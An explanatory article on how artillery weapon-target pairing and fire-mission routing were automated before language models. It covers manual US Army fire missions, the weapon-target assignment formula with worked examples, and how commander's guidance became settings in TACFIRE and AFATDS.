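# Automated weapon-target pairing and fire-mission routing before language models

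## The decisions inside an artillery fire mission

Weapon-target pairing is the choice of which shooter engages which target, and with what munition. A shooter is any unit or weapon that can engage the target, such as a gun battery, a rocket launcher, a mortar, an aircraft or a strike drone. In artillery, this choice is one step in a fire mission, which is an order to engage one target with indirect fire and runs from the request to the end of firing. Indirect fire is fire at something the gun crew cannot see. The soldier who finds the target, the officer who picks the guns and the crew that fires them are usually kilometres apart, and for most of the twentieth century they worked with maps, printed tables and voice radio. Armies then gave parts of this work to computers, first the aiming calculations and later the choice of guns and ammunition.

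Five artillery and battlefield systems make up most of the history:

- TACFIRE, the US Army's tactical fire direction system, was in service by the early 1980s, and its users had their own training programme in the U.S. Army's *The field artillery cannon battalion, TACFIRE* (1984).
- AFATDS, the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, succeeded it in the 1990s and has its own entry in the U.S. Marine Corps' *Fire Support Coordination in the Ground Combat Element* (2001).
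- GIS Arta is a Ukrainian program for sending targets to dispersed guns, which Ukrainian gunners have used since 2014.
- Kropyva, a map and gunnery application for tablets, came out of Ukrainian volunteer work in the same period.
- Delta, a shared digital map of the battlefield, also began with Ukrainian volunteers, and Ukraine's government approved it for the defence forces in 2023.

The air-defence systems Aegis (on US Navy ships) and Patriot (on land) serve as a contrast, because their operators have far less time.

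"Before language models" describes a kind of software more than a period, since Delta is still in use. These systems use fixed rules (this type of target goes to the front of the queue), map software (this point lies inside a forbidden area) and optimisation (a search for the assignment with the best score). Delta also uses computer vision to pick out vehicles in drone video. None of these systems uses a program trained on text to interpret or write orders.

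### One mission by hand

Two US Army texts describe the procedure in enough detail to follow it. *FM 6-30* is the observers' manual of 16 July 1991, and *Delivery of Fires* is the chapter on fire direction in FM 6-20-1, the manual for cannon battalions. The chapter is undated, but it refers readers to a circular on automated gunnery that the observers' manual lists under April 1989, so it probably belongs to an edition of about 1990 rather than the 1983 edition, *Field artillery cannon battalion*. Both texts are doctrine, so they are better evidence of who was supposed to decide than of what soldiers did in combat.

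Before anyone sees a target, the commander of the infantry or tanks that the guns support (the maneuver commander) assigns planned targets to particular observers and sets the criteria for shooting at them. For example, the Army wants the commander to decide in advance whether an observer should call for fire at a single enemy vehicle or wait for a platoon.

The company's fire support officer, an artillery lieutenant who advises the company commander, decides how requests for fire are routed. Routing is the path a fire mission takes between observer, headquarters and shooter, including the people it stops at along the way. The officer can let a platoon's observer call on any available weapon, assign the observer to one unit and require permission for each mission that uses another, or have every request go through his own team, which refers it to a suitable weapon. Letting the observer choose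 is fastest but gives the officer the least control, and the Army generally reserves it for highly trained observers. The officer can set a different rule for each platoon, and he listens to all the calls under every rule.

When an observer sees an infantry platoon in the open, he decides whether it is worth shells and, unless the commander's guidance has already fixed it, what the shells should achieve. Suppression keeps the enemy from doing his job while the fire lasts. Neutralization knocks a unit out for a time, and the U.S. Army puts the threshold at 10 percent casualties. Destruction, at 30 percent, normally puts the unit out of action permanently. The observer's team must also make sure that the target is lawful. The Army warns, for example, against using a battalion of 155-millimetre howitzers to fire cluster shells at a sniper in a heavily populated town, which wastes firepower and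 may break the law of war's rule of proportionality.

The observer then sends a call for fire, a request that gives the target's location and description. In one of the manual's sample missions, the observer says he will adjust fire, gives a map grid, reports an infantry platoon in the open, and asks for cluster shells. The fire direction center, the cell that controls the guns, reads each part back. It also challenges him with two code letters to verify his identity, and a reply that takes more than 20 seconds is suspect.

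The request goes to the fire direction officer, who runs the center. According to *Delivery of Fires*, he can attack at once, wait until a current mission ends, pass the mission to another center, or cancel it. Deciding whether and how to attack a target, and with which unit, is called tactical fire direction, and it results in the fire order. The observer may ask for a particular unit, but only a headquarters above the battalion can specify one. The officer may also change the observer's request. In one example, the observer asks for cluster shells and the officer instead chooses high-explosive shells with a proximity fuze, which burst above the ground.

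The center reports the decision to the observer in a message that lists who will fire, what has changed, how many rounds per gun, and a target number. If the shells are likely to scatter widely in range (a probable error of 38 metres or more), the center also warns him.

The next step is technical fire direction, which means computing the aiming data for the guns once the attack is decided. Soldiers in the battery's own fire direction center start from the positions of the gun and target and correct for muzzle velocity, propellant temperature, shell weight and weather. When they work by hand, they measure distance and direction on a firing chart, a scaled plot of the ground. The U.S. Army's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Field Artillery Manual Cannon Gunnery* (1996) still covered the chart, although the Army's *Operation of M18 Cannon Gunnery* (1970) had already described a computer,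 the M18 gun direction computer or FADAC, as the primary means of solving the gunnery problem.

The crews set direction and elevation, load and fire. Normally one gun fires first and the observer corrects the fall of shot. When the rounds land close enough to the target, he calls for fire for effect from the whole unit. If he said "at my command" in his request, the guns load and wait for his order to fire. The command "check firing" stops the guns at once.

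### The eight questions of a fire order

The Army's *Delivery of Fires* breaks the officer's decision into eight parts. It does not distinguish arithmetic from judgment, so the right-hand column is an interpretation.

| Matter | What the officer has to settle | What kind of question it is |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the target | Is it safe to fire? Is the target in range, and are there hills in the way? | Mostly calculation |
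| Nature of the target | How large is it, and how well protected? | Judgment, from the observer's description |
| Ammunition available | What do the batteries have on hand? | A count |
| Firing units available | Who is in range and ready? | Calculation |
| Commander's guidance | What do we want to do to the target? | Judgment, largely made earlier |
| Request for fire | What did the observer ask for? Can the battalion give it? Should it? | Calculation for "can", judgment for "should" |
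| Munitions effects | How should the battalion attack this target with this ammunition? | Calculation with an uncertain result |
| Tactical situation | When should it fire, and with what special instructions? | Judgment |

About half of the items on the list seem suited to a computer, which can store an ammunition count and compare a distance with a maximum range faster than a lieutenant with a map. Its answers are only as accurate as the last reported figures, but the lieutenant's written records had the same limitation.

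Munitions effects are the most mathematical of the eight questions, but officers working by hand often did less calculation for them than for the others. The Army compiled effectiveness tables from test firings, combat results and modelling, but advised battalion and battery centers against using them on unexpected targets because the lookup took too long. Officers used a simplified graphical scale or their experience instead. A computer with the same tables in memory could calculate the effects that people under time pressure had been estimating.

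The tables also contain human judgments, which carry into every calculation that relies on them. For troops on the attack, the analysis assumes that half are standing and half lying down when the first volley lands, and that all are lying down afterwards. The Army cautioned that no number of volleys guarantees the expected damage, since the figures are averages and about half of the rounds will do less.

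Officers may also judge the same target differently. A battalion's fire direction officer may see a single automatic weapon as no threat to the brigade's mission, while the officer in a battery supporting the company under fire from it may think it critical. They can agree on the facts and still disagree because they have different responsibilities. The disagreement matters when there are more requests for fire than guns available. The Army then wants the maneuver commander, or the fire support coordinator who acts for him, to decide which missions are critical and which will wait or go unfired.

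A fire order has to settle the same eight matters with or without a computer, which fits the Army's view that automation "does not change what we do but how we do it." That view leaves open who settles them and how long before the shot. Two terms are needed to describe this. Guidance settings are a commander's priorities and limits, entered in the software as values that it applies to every mission. TACFIRE's users called them commander's criteria. An intervention point is a setting that makes the software stop a mission and show it to an operator before continuing. AFATDS relied heavily on intervention points.

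### Clearance and the right to order fire

Clearance of fires is the check that a mission will not endanger friendly troops, aircraft or protected places such as hospitals. Friendly troops may have moved into the area, or an aircraft may be crossing it. Responsibility for this check is shared. The company's fire support team monitors requests within the company to prevent fire on its own side, and the fire direction officer must ensure that his choice of weapon does not endanger friendly forces. A target within 600 metres of friendly positions counts as "danger close", which may rule out a particular weapon or calibre.

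Staffs do part of the checking in advance by drawing fire support coordination measures on the map. These are lines and areas that show where fire is permitted, restricted or forbidden. (Older manuals say "coordinating"; the U.S. Army's *Fire Support* (2011) records that joint doctrine changed the word in 2006.) Beyond a coordinated fire line, artillery may generally fire without asking the unit that holds the ground. A free-fire area is similarly permissive, while a no-fire area forbids fire, with stated exceptions. These measures reduce radio calls because a commander has already given or refused permission for a whole piece of ground before anyone knows what will appear there.

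That is probably why doctrine treats clearance as part of planning and preparation. In 2011 the U.S. Army placed it under preparation, before the section on execution, and the U.S. Marine Corps put clearance procedures and message routing together in its planning chapter. But a no-fire area protects people only while the map is accurate, and no overlay will show a patrol that has strayed from its route. Someone still has to ask the units nearby, which takes time when the observer wants fire quickly.

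Engagement authority is the right to order an attack on a target, held by a named commander or delegated by one. It is separate from clearance, which concerns whether the fire would endanger anyone on the friendly side, and a mission can have either one without the other. In the mission described above, the observer can only request fire. The fire direction officer decides under authority delegated by the commander, whose guidance can widen or narrow it.

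### A test for human judgment

Here, a decision counts as human judgment if a person had the information, time and authority to decide differently. For each system, the questions are therefore who made the decision, when and with what information, and whether that person could have made a different one.

In a manual fire mission, the observer, the fire direction officer and the gun crew have different information and different grounds for stopping the mission. The observer sees the target and can choose not to call for fire, but he does not know how much ammunition is left or who else is asking for it. The fire direction officer knows both and can refuse the mission, but he knows the target only from a short description and a grid reference. The U.S. Army estimated that an observer with map, compass and binoculars misplaced targets by about 500 metres on average, no better than in the Second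 World War. Laser range finders improved on this considerably. The gun crew receives a direction, an elevation, a shell, a fuze and a number of rounds. It can stop for a fault or a safety violation, but it has no basis for objecting to the target, because these instructions would be much the same whatever the target was.

Even without a computer, some missions involve no choice of guns or ammunition at the moment of firing. When an observer calls for immediate suppression, he sends the target's grid location and his authentication in a single transmission, and normally two guns fire two rounds under the unit's standing procedure. Final protective fire, a prearranged line of shells against an enemy assault, needs only the order to fire. In both cases the observer chooses when to fire, but people chose the guns and ammunition earlier, when they had time to think and could not yet see the attack.

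## Weapon-target pairing as a calculation

A fire direction officer with one request and several idle batteries can usually find a good pairing by running down a list. The choice gets harder when several targets come in together, because a battery firing at one target can't fire at the others. Mathematicians call this the weapon-target assignment problem. Merrill Flood suggested a model of it at a Princeton conference in March 1957, according to *Flood's Assignment Model for Small Kill Levels*, a letter to the journal *Operations Research*. Alan Manne simplified the model in *A Target-Assignment Problem* (1958), the starting point for most later work. He found that linear programming, a standard method for problems in which each quantity adds to the total in fixed proportion, usually comes close to the best assignment.

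### The formula

The problem starts with a list of targets and a stock of weapons. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, state it with four quantities:

- Vⱼ is the value of target j, a number that expresses how much its destruction is worth.
- pᵢⱼ is the probability that one weapon of type i destroys target j.
- Wᵢ is the number of weapons of type i available.
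- xᵢⱼ is the number of weapons of type i sent against target j. These are the unknowns. They must be whole numbers, and those for each type of weapon may not add up to more than Wᵢ.

The aim is to choose the xᵢⱼ that make this sum as small as possible:

Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

1 − pᵢⱼ is the chance that target j survives one shot from a weapon of type i, and raising it to the power xᵢⱼ gives the chance that the target survives all the shots from that type. Πᵢ multiplies these chances across all weapon types. Multiplying the result by Vⱼ gives the target's expected surviving value, meaning the average over many repetitions, and Σⱼ adds up these values across all targets. Minimising this sum is the same as maximising the expected value destroyed, because the two always add up to the total value of the targets.

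Because the formula multiplies chances of survival, each further shot at the same target adds less than the one before. If each shot has a 50 percent chance of destroying the target, two shots destroy it 75 percent of the time and three shots 87.5 percent. At some point the next weapon is more useful against a less valuable target that nobody has fired at yet.

### Two weapons and two targets

Suppose weapon A destroys target 1 with probability 0.6 and target 2 with probability 0.5. Weapon B destroys target 1 with probability 0.5 and target 2 with probability 0.1. Each weapon can fire once. Target 1 is worth 10. The table gives the expected value destroyed for each way of assigning both weapons, first with target 2 worth 8 and then with it worth 5.

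| Assignment | Target 2 worth 8 | Target 2 worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A at target 1, B at target 2 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| B at target 1, A at target 2 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Both at target 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Both at target 2 | 4.4 | 2.75 |

If the request for target 1 arrives first and gets its best weapon, A, only B is left for target 2, where it is almost useless. The total expected value destroyed is then 6.8. Swapping the weapons lowers the expected value destroyed by 1 point at target 1 but raises it by 3.2 at target 2, for a total of 9.

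If someone rates target 2 at 5 instead of 8, the best assignment is to fire both weapons at target 1. The assignment changes when the value of target 2 falls below 6. The guns, the ground and the enemy are the same in both cases, so a number set by a person determines whether either weapon fires at target 2.

The person who sets that number cannot easily foresee its effect, because the threshold of 6 depends on everything else in the calculation. If B's probability of destroying target 1 rose to 0.8, the threshold would fall to 2.4, and A would fire at a target 2 worth 5. An officer who settled on 5 the week before could not have known which weapons would be ready.

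The formula requires a value for each target, not just a ranking. If a commander says only "target 1 before target 2", the value of target 2 could be either 8 or 5, and the two figures lead to different orders for weapon A. Somebody has to turn the ranking into numbers, which adds information that the commander may never have given.

### How hard the calculation is

If two weapons each fire at one of two targets, there are four possible assignments to compare. With 20 different weapons and 20 targets, there are 20 to the power of 20, or about 10 to the power of 26. A computer checking a billion assignments each second would need more than three billion years to check them all.

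Some methods avoid checking every possible assignment, but none is known to solve every large case quickly. In 1986 Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved that the problem is NP-complete, which places it in a large family of problems for which nobody has found such a method. A fast method for any one of them would yield fast methods for all. *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014), a paper on a related allocation problem, describes the proof more cautiously as showing "at least weakly" NP-completeness. It also gives a method that gets as close to the best answer as the user wants, in reasonable time, if the number of targets is fixed.

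The proof influenced military design almost at once. *Algorithm Suite for SDI MidCourse Weapons Allocation* (1987) describes software for an American defence against ballistic missiles and cites NP-completeness as the reason for using heuristics, procedures that usually find a good answer but don't guarantee the best one.

A common heuristic is maximum marginal return, which repeatedly makes the single pairing that adds the most expected value. In the example, with target 2 worth 8, it first sends A to target 1 for 6 points. B would then add 2 points at target 1 and 0.8 at target 2, so B goes to target 1 as well. The total is 8, better than first come, first served but short of the best possible 9. The heuristic falls short here because A and B differ. Ahuja and colleagues note that it does give the best answer when all the weapons are identical, a case for which exact methods date from the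 late 1950s.

Before Ahuja and colleagues' work, no exact method could solve even a case with 20 weapons and 20 targets. They used branch and bound, which divides the possible assignments into groups and discards a group when even an optimistic estimate of its best member is worse than an assignment already found. Their best version solved a case with 80 weapons and 80 targets exactly, but it took just over 16 hours on a 2003 desktop computer. They also developed a heuristic that starts from a good assignment and moves weapons among targets until no change it can find helps. It came within 0.0003 percent of the best answer to the same case in 0.16 seconds, and took 1.1 seconds for 200 weapons and 200 targets.

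Exact methods have since become much faster. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large‐Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch‐Price‐And‐Cut*, report exact solutions in seconds for problems that used to take hours, and say their method can handle 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop. A battalion has far fewer guns, so computing time is probably no longer a reason for an artillery headquarters to avoid optimisation.

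Ahuja and colleagues tested their methods on random numbers because "data for the real-life instances is classified". They drew target values between 25 and 100 and kill probabilities between 0.60 and 0.90, so every weapon in their tests was fairly effective against every target, whereas real batteries are often out of range or have the wrong ammunition. The tests show that computers can solve the formula quickly, but not whether an army can supply numbers good enough to be worth optimising.

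All of this concerns the static version of the problem, in which every target is known at the start and all the weapons fire in a single round. *The weapon-target assignment problem* (Kline, Ahner and Hill, 2019) surveys both this version and dynamic ones, in which weapons fire in stages and somebody may check the result in between. In the example, with target 2 worth 8, B could fire first at target 1. If B succeeds, A fires at target 2, and if B fails, A fires at target 1. Checking between shots raises the expected value destroyed from 9 to 10 with the same two shots. The pause would also give a person a chance to reconsider, although a mobile target may be gone by then, and the example doesn't account for the effects of delay.

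### Filtering and ranking

Software can also choose a shooter by filtering and ranking instead of optimising. It discards shooters that are out of range, out of ammunition or barred by a restriction on the map, then ranks the rest by a measure such as expected effect or time to fire. The first shooter on the list gets the mission, or an operator picks from the list. This method handles one target at a time.

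The calculation closely resembles what an officer does by hand. Of the eight considerations in the Army's fire order, range, ammunition and the readiness of the batteries work mostly as filters, while munitions effects and the commander's guidance help rank the remaining options. Staffs choosing between larger weapons follow a similar pattern. Rogers (2006), in *Army Tactical Missile System and Fixed-Wing Aircraft Capabilities*, a thesis by a US Air Force major, takes six factors from joint doctrine: deconfliction (keeping missiles and aircraft out of each other's way), effectiveness, responsiveness, range, accuracy and threat. Some of these can rule a weapon out. For example, a missile guided by satellite to fixed coordinates has great difficulty hitting a moving target. Others are matters of degree, and because doctrine gave only general advice on them, Rogers set out to build an attack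 guidance matrix, a table that would help a staff choose quickly.

Both texts describe people filtering and ranking. They do not establish that TACFIRE or AFATDS selected shooters in the same way, because software need not copy the manual procedure it replaces. The large literature on the assignment problem, some of it paid for by defence agencies, does not show that either system optimised across several targets.

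The two methods can give different results because filtering and ranking depends on the order in which requests arrive. In the example, both weapons pass every filter and A ranks first for both targets. If the request for target 1 arrives first, A is assigned to it and the result is a poor 6.8. If the request for target 2 arrives first, A is assigned to target 2 and B to target 1, and the result is 9, the best possible. Ranking the requests by importance before choosing weapons would not help, since target 1 is more valuable and would again be assigned A.

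Rogers describes a real problem of the same kind. An Army missile may be able to reach a target soonest, but aircraft that are refuelling, attacking other targets or supporting troops may first have to leave the airspace along its path. A list that ranks weapons by how soon each can reach a single target leaves out the disruption to those other missions.

Filtering and ranking still has advantages that the formula does not capture. When requests arrive several minutes apart, there is often nothing to optimise, because the first mission is over before the second begins. The operator can also check each reason for a recommendation, such as that two other batteries were out of range and a third had no suitable shells. In an optimal assignment, target 1 may get the worse weapon because of another target twenty kilometres away, and the operator would have to examine the whole problem to see that.

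Optimisation also requires whoever computes the assignment to have all the data. If weapons and targets are paired one to one, the Hungarian method, a procedure for matching two lists, finds the best assignment in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the lists' length. But *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) points out that either a central coordinator must compute the assignment and send it out, or every participant must hold the same complete table of scores for the possible pairings. Batteries with unreliable radio links may not be able to do either.

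### Where human judgment enters the mathematics

People exercise judgment when they assign target values, estimate effects and set constraints. Once these inputs are fixed, solving the formula requires no further judgment.

Commanders can enter target values in the software as priorities, and Ukraine has assigned points to destroyed targets. The formula adds the values together whatever their source, so two targets worth 5 count as much as one worth 10. This is often wrong, because separate values cannot show how the benefit of destroying one target depends on whether another is also destroyed. For example, if two radars cover the same valley, destroying one may achieve almost nothing, while destroying both opens the valley to aircraft.

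Estimates of effect influence the answer as much as target values do, though they look more like facts. With target 2 worth 8, the best assignment sends A there as long as A's chance of destroying it is above 0.375. If an analyst revises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.3, both weapons go to target 1, just as they do when a commander lowers the value of target 2 to 5. The commander may never hear of the analyst's revision. The estimates also depend on what counts as success. In the formula, a target is either destroyed or survives, but an observer may only want it suppressed.

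Multiplying the chances of survival also assumes that the weapons miss independently. Artillery often violates this assumption because several batteries may fire at the same reported location, and if the observer got that location wrong, they will probably all miss. Suppose that the figures of 0.6 and 0.5 for target 1 already include a one-in-five chance that the location is wrong. Firing both weapons at it then destroys it with probability 0.725 instead of 0.8. The expected value falls from 8 to 7.25, and the value at which target 2 becomes worth attacking drops from 6 to 4.5.

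Constraints rule out assignments regardless of their score. If target 2 lies in a no-fire area, the software can set the number of weapons assigned to it to zero. Ahuja and colleagues mention upper and lower limits on the number of weapons for each target. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) adds a minimum probability of success for targets that must be hit with near certainty. If a commander required at least a 70 percent chance of destroying target 1, both weapons would have to fire at it, however valuable target 2 was.

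Somebody must also decide what to maximise. Norkin considers an alternative aim, the probability of hitting every target, which ignores the targets' values. B would fire at target 1 and A at target 2 even if target 2 were worth almost nothing, because firing both weapons at one target leaves no chance of hitting the other.

### What the formula leaves out

The basic formula allows weapons to stay unused, but it assigns no value to saving them. Another shot can only reduce the expected surviving value of the targets or leave it unchanged, so as long as ammunition remains and any target on the list has some value, firing always scores at least as well as waiting.

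Norkin corrects this by subtracting points for each weapon used. Suppose the deduction is the same for every shot in the example where target 2 is worth 8. If it is below 3 points, both weapons fire as before. Between 3 and 6, only A fires, and it switches to target 1. Above 6, neither fires. The software can now recommend holding fire, but someone must first decide what a shell is worth compared with a target.

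The calculation also leaves out doubt about a target's identity, counting every entry on the list at full value however uncertain the observer was. A staff could allow for this by multiplying the value by the probability that the report is correct. If there is a 30 percent chance that target 2 is an empty wreck, its value falls from 8 to 5.6, which is below the threshold of 6, so A should join B in firing at target 1. This is enough when a mistake only wastes a shell. If the vehicle might be an ambulance, reducing its value toward zero understates the harm a mistake would do.

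Harm to civilians needs a separate term, because a shell can kill bystanders whether or not it destroys its target. The harm depends on the weapon and the place, so the term belongs to each pairing and not to the target's value. Suppose target 1 is in a town and a staff subtracts a penalty for every shot fired at it. If target 2 is still worth 8 points, the best assignment with a penalty of 4 is still to send B against target 1, but with a penalty of 5 it is to fire both weapons at target 2. A sufficiently valuable target in the town would outweigh either penalty. A no-fire area around the town would forbid the shot whatever the target's value, but it would continue to do so after the inhabitants had left, until somebody changed the map.

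## Commander's guidance written as computer settings

The staff of an artillery battalion that used TACFIRE typed many of the assignment formula's inputs, including priorities, desired effects and prohibitions, into files before the battle. An officer working by hand decides all eight items in a fire order for each mission. With TACFIRE, the staff decided several of them in advance for whole classes of targets, and the computer applied those decisions to each request as it arrived.

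### TACFIRE's four files

The TACFIRE computer was "simply a device that produces a fire order", according to *Delivery of Fires*. It drew on four files, and its fire orders would match the commander's wishes only if the battalion kept all four accurate.

The support geometry file held the map restrictions: no-fire areas, free-fire areas, coordinated fire lines and corridors reserved for aircraft. Staffs had to add new areas and delete lapsed ones. The ammunition and fire unit file recorded where each firing unit was, how many of its guns worked and which shells it had left. The battalion's operations and intelligence section took the lead in keeping this file current and helped the fire direction center with the map.

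The other two files, for fire-mission modification and attack methods, held the guidance settings, or commander's criteria. Errors in these are harder to discover. If the ammunition file lists smoke shells that a battery has already fired, the battery can report the mistake when the order arrives, but if the criteria give priority to the wrong type of target, the fire order looks normal and nobody at the guns has a reason to question it.

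The staff started from defaults on TACFIRE's master tape, which contained the Army's effectiveness tables. The computer could use these tables to select the type and amount of ammunition and the number of units for each target. Commander's criteria changed the defaults. For example, a commander might want to save one type of shell for a later phase, even where the tables rated it best.

For each type of target, the staff could set either a percentage of casualties, normally for soft targets such as soldiers in the open, or a number of volleys, normally for hardened ones such as an observation post in a bunker. They could also limit how many volleys the computer would plan for before it considered another unit. If the limit was four volleys and one battery would need six to cause the desired casualties, the computer considered a second battery. If the battalion could not deliver the volume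 of fire the criteria required, TACFIRE automatically prepared a request for additional fires to a reinforcing artillery battalion or the division's artillery headquarters.

The staff could also exclude a firing unit, rule out a combination of shell and fuze, or set the order in which the computer picked units. TACFIRE applied these limits to up to 15 firing units.

Three more fields controlled priority. PZONE gave priority to targets in a chosen zone, PTYPE to chosen types of target, and PSHEL to munitions that mattered at the time, such as smoke during an advance or illumination shells in a night defence.

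### One request through the queue

Suppose a brigade commander wants the battalion leading his attack to have priority for artillery fire. The staff enter that battalion's zone in PZONE. Two requests from elsewhere are already waiting when an observer with the lead battalion reports infantry in the open, either by voice or with a digital message device. Because the target lies inside the zone, TACFIRE moves the request ahead of the other two for the fire direction officer's immediate review.

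TACFIRE tests the target's location, which only approximates what the commander asked for. If the lead battalion's observer sees enemy guns a kilometre outside the zone, his request gets no priority from PZONE, although those guns may be the ones shelling his battalion. A neighbouring unit's request for fire on a minor target inside the zone goes to the front of the queue.

The fire direction officer sees a proposed attack along with the request. If he accepts it, the order goes to the battery's or platoon's own fire direction center, where another computer calculates the aiming data and sends it to a display at each howitzer. When several batteries were to fire together, the Army wanted officers to give orders by voice as well as digitally to keep the guns synchronized.

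When he works by hand, he has to plan the attack himself, so he must think about the target at least briefly. With TACFIRE, he can approve an attack without going through the reasons for it, but he has to notice a problem to reject it. The Army saw this as a benefit because the computer could do much of the sorting when there were more requests than the guns could handle.

Accepting the computer's answer also meant accepting the Army's view that firing a single battery at each target usually spread the guns too thinly to achieve much. The Army told officers that, according to both the effectiveness tables and TACFIRE's solutions, most worthwhile targets needed volleys from a battalion or more. An officer who accepted the defaults would therefore tend to attack fewer targets, with more shells at each.

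### Who wrote the entries

The Army thought the maneuver commander would probably be unable to set the specific values for his supporting artillery, so it gave the job to the fire support coordinator and his staff, who had to analyse his guidance and develop the entries. A brigade's coordinator is the commander of the artillery battalion that supports it, according to an Army manual on urban operations published by The Black Vault. *FM 6-20-40*, the U.S. Army's manual for fire support in a brigade, describes the work of such staffs as translating the commander's "concepts and desires".

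They often had to repeat the translation. *Delivery of Fires* forbids setting either of the two criteria files by standing procedure, because priorities change between operations and even between phases of one operation.

Staffs did much of this work on paper first. *Target Value Analysis*, an appendix to the brigade manual, describes the full procedure for a division. The staff start with what they expect the enemy to do and 13 categories of target, from command posts to fuel supplies. They identify high-value targets, which the enemy commander needs for his plan, and rank them by relative worth and their own commander's guidance. They then remove targets that the division's weapons cannot reach or defeat, or that its sensors cannot find regularly and in time. The remaining targets are high-payoff targets, whose loss would substantially help the friendly side.

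Next the staff fill in an attack guidance matrix. They give each category a letter for the effect (suppress, neutralize or destroy) and another for timing. "I" means attack immediately, "A" means attack as the targets are found, and "P" means plan. No more than two categories should be marked "I", and one of them is always nuclear and chemical weapons. The operations and fire support staff recommend the matrix, and the commander approves it.

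This approval is a check on the translators, but the commander approves only a page of letters. The staff still has to convert a letter N for antitank missile teams into a number before a computer can use it. They might enter 10 percent casualties, the Army's threshold for neutralizing a unit. But the commander may only have said that he wanted those teams kept quiet while his tanks crossed a valley, which the Army would call suppression. In that case, the setting applies a casualty rule all day when he wanted the teams suppressed for only ten minutes.

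The reasons for guidance are even easier to lose. *Target Value Analysis* gives the example of a commander who does not want to shoot at enemy command posts because his side is learning a lot from their radio traffic, so the staff change the category from A to P. But P also covers targets not worth shooting at for now and targets being saved for a scheduled bombardment. If the enemy stops using his radios, the reason for sparing the command posts disappears, but the category stays P. The staff could write the reason in the matrix's remarks column, where a person might read it, but TACFIRE could not act on it.

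Translating the commander's guidance into settings also adds things he never said. Where he gives no guidance, the computer follows the effectiveness tables, just as if he had ordered it. Where he spoke in general terms, the staff have to choose exact figures. This may improve the guidance if it leads them to ask him questions, such as what he would give up to destroy a radar, and he has time to answer. If he is too busy, the staff choose the figure themselves and it is entered under his name.

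### Settings that go out of date

*Delivery of Fires* warns that a change in the tactical situation can make earlier guidance inadequate or even "dangerously wrong". Expected ammunition may not arrive, the battalion may lose guns, or a new enemy unit may appear. The Army thought updating guidance was just as important when working by hand, but that the need was then "much less easily overlooked".

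The likely reason is that an officer issuing a fire order manually has to work out what the commander wants done to the target, which gives him a chance to notice that the guidance no longer makes sense. TACFIRE would apply the old guidance without anyone repeating it. The difference is one of degree, because a fire direction center working by hand also relies on written attack guidance and a standard fire order. These can go out of date too, and a tired officer can follow either one without thinking.

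The Army made the fire direction officer responsible for seeking new guidance from the fire support coordinator and adjusting the criteria. He also reviewed missions, so a sudden change in the battle would probably bring him more requests just when he most needed to adjust the criteria.

An officer could manually override the commander's criteria at any time if the situation was urgent enough. This protects against a bad rule if the officer recognises the bad result in time. But the override does not change the rule, so the next similar target will get the same treatment unless somebody also changes the file.

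An officer could refuse a single TACFIRE recommendation fairly easily, but doing without the computer altogether was much harder. The battalion's TACFIRE shelter had no space designed for a manual fire direction center, and the unit lacked the people and equipment for a full backup. The Army advised battalions to prepare long in advance and to keep a current map, ammunition count and set of written guidance on hand.

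### What AFATDS added

The Army began developing AFATDS because TACFIRE was becoming obsolete, according to *Battlefield Automation* (1987), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. GAO found problems that would delay AFATDS by three years for light divisions and five for heavy ones. By 1997 the programme covered 3,266 systems at a total cost of about $1.13 billion, according to *Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS)*, by the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test & Evaluation.

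TACFIRE already had a field for high-payoff targets, but AFATDS used more detailed guidance about them. Colonel Raymond Odierno and Major Thomas Swingle of the 1st Cavalry Division, the first division to receive AFATDS, described the settings in the Army's artillery journal, *Field Artillery*, in 1996. The division's staff entered a high-payoff target list and target selection standards, which are the tests a report must pass before the software treats it as a target. They also set the weights for a target's type, its location and the priority of the unit asking for fire. Another setting, the separation distance, stopped two reports of the same target from producing two missions.

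The resulting order of attack did not depend on which request came first. Boutelle and Filak (1996) also say this in *AFATDS*, and add that a commander could limit the use of selected units to save their ammunition. Colonel Steven Boutelle managed the Army's programme, and Ronald Filak worked for Computer Sciences Corporation.

AFATDS could also choose among many more kinds of weapon. In *Field Artillery* (1995), Captain Earl Noble and Kurt Meisenzahl of the AFATDS development team list mortars, cannons, rockets, missiles, aircraft and naval guns. A staff now had to tell the software which kind to try first for targets of a given importance. Geoffrey Youngblood, Geoffrey Buhlig and Christopher Love of the 1st Cavalry Division give an imaginary example, also in *Field Artillery*. A battalion asks for more fire than its mortars and artillery can deliver. The brigade has no aircraft available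 and its naval guns are out of range, so the request goes up to the division, where AFATDS selects an air wing with suitable bombs. Officers on the ground had made such choices before, but staffs now had to enter their weapon preferences in the database before anyone asked for fire.

AFATDS also changed who entered the data. The artillery's fire direction center had done most of this work with TACFIRE, but the fire support element, the cell that advises the maneuver commander at his own headquarters, took charge of the initial AFATDS database. Odierno and Swingle thought this gave the work to the people who best understood the maneuver commander's intent. The artillery headquarters still entered its own preferences, such as the usual fire order for each type of target and the units barred from certain missions. Brigades then added their commanders' guidance to the division's. A battalion's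 settings could therefore have several authors, and the brigade commander may have known only some of them.

A manager at Raytheon, which made AFATDS by the time of the 2003 Iraq war, called it "a rules-based expert system" in AFCEA's *Gunnery Tool Hits the Mark*. An expert system applies rules written by people, not learned from examples, to the facts of a case, much as a tax program applies the tax code to a salary. Odierno and Swingle insisted that AFATDS "is not an automated decision maker", while Noble and Meisenzahl expected it to rank targets automatically and start engaging them as the commander had dictated. These descriptions conflict unless setting the rule is the only decision and the engagement merely applies it. For the people near a target, choosing to fire at it is surely a decision too.

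### Learning to write guidance

AFATDS was easy to use for basic tasks, according to Odierno and Swingle, but mastering it took computer literacy and a wish to understand the system. The Army's artillery school ran one course for operators and another for the officers who supervised them. Fire support specialists, who worked beside the maneuver commander, now needed as much training as the specialists in the fire direction center. Trained people kept leaving, so the 1st Cavalry Division Artillery had to keep training individuals every week and holding a 36-hour field exercise every month, in which staffs from the division down to the firing platoons practised together.

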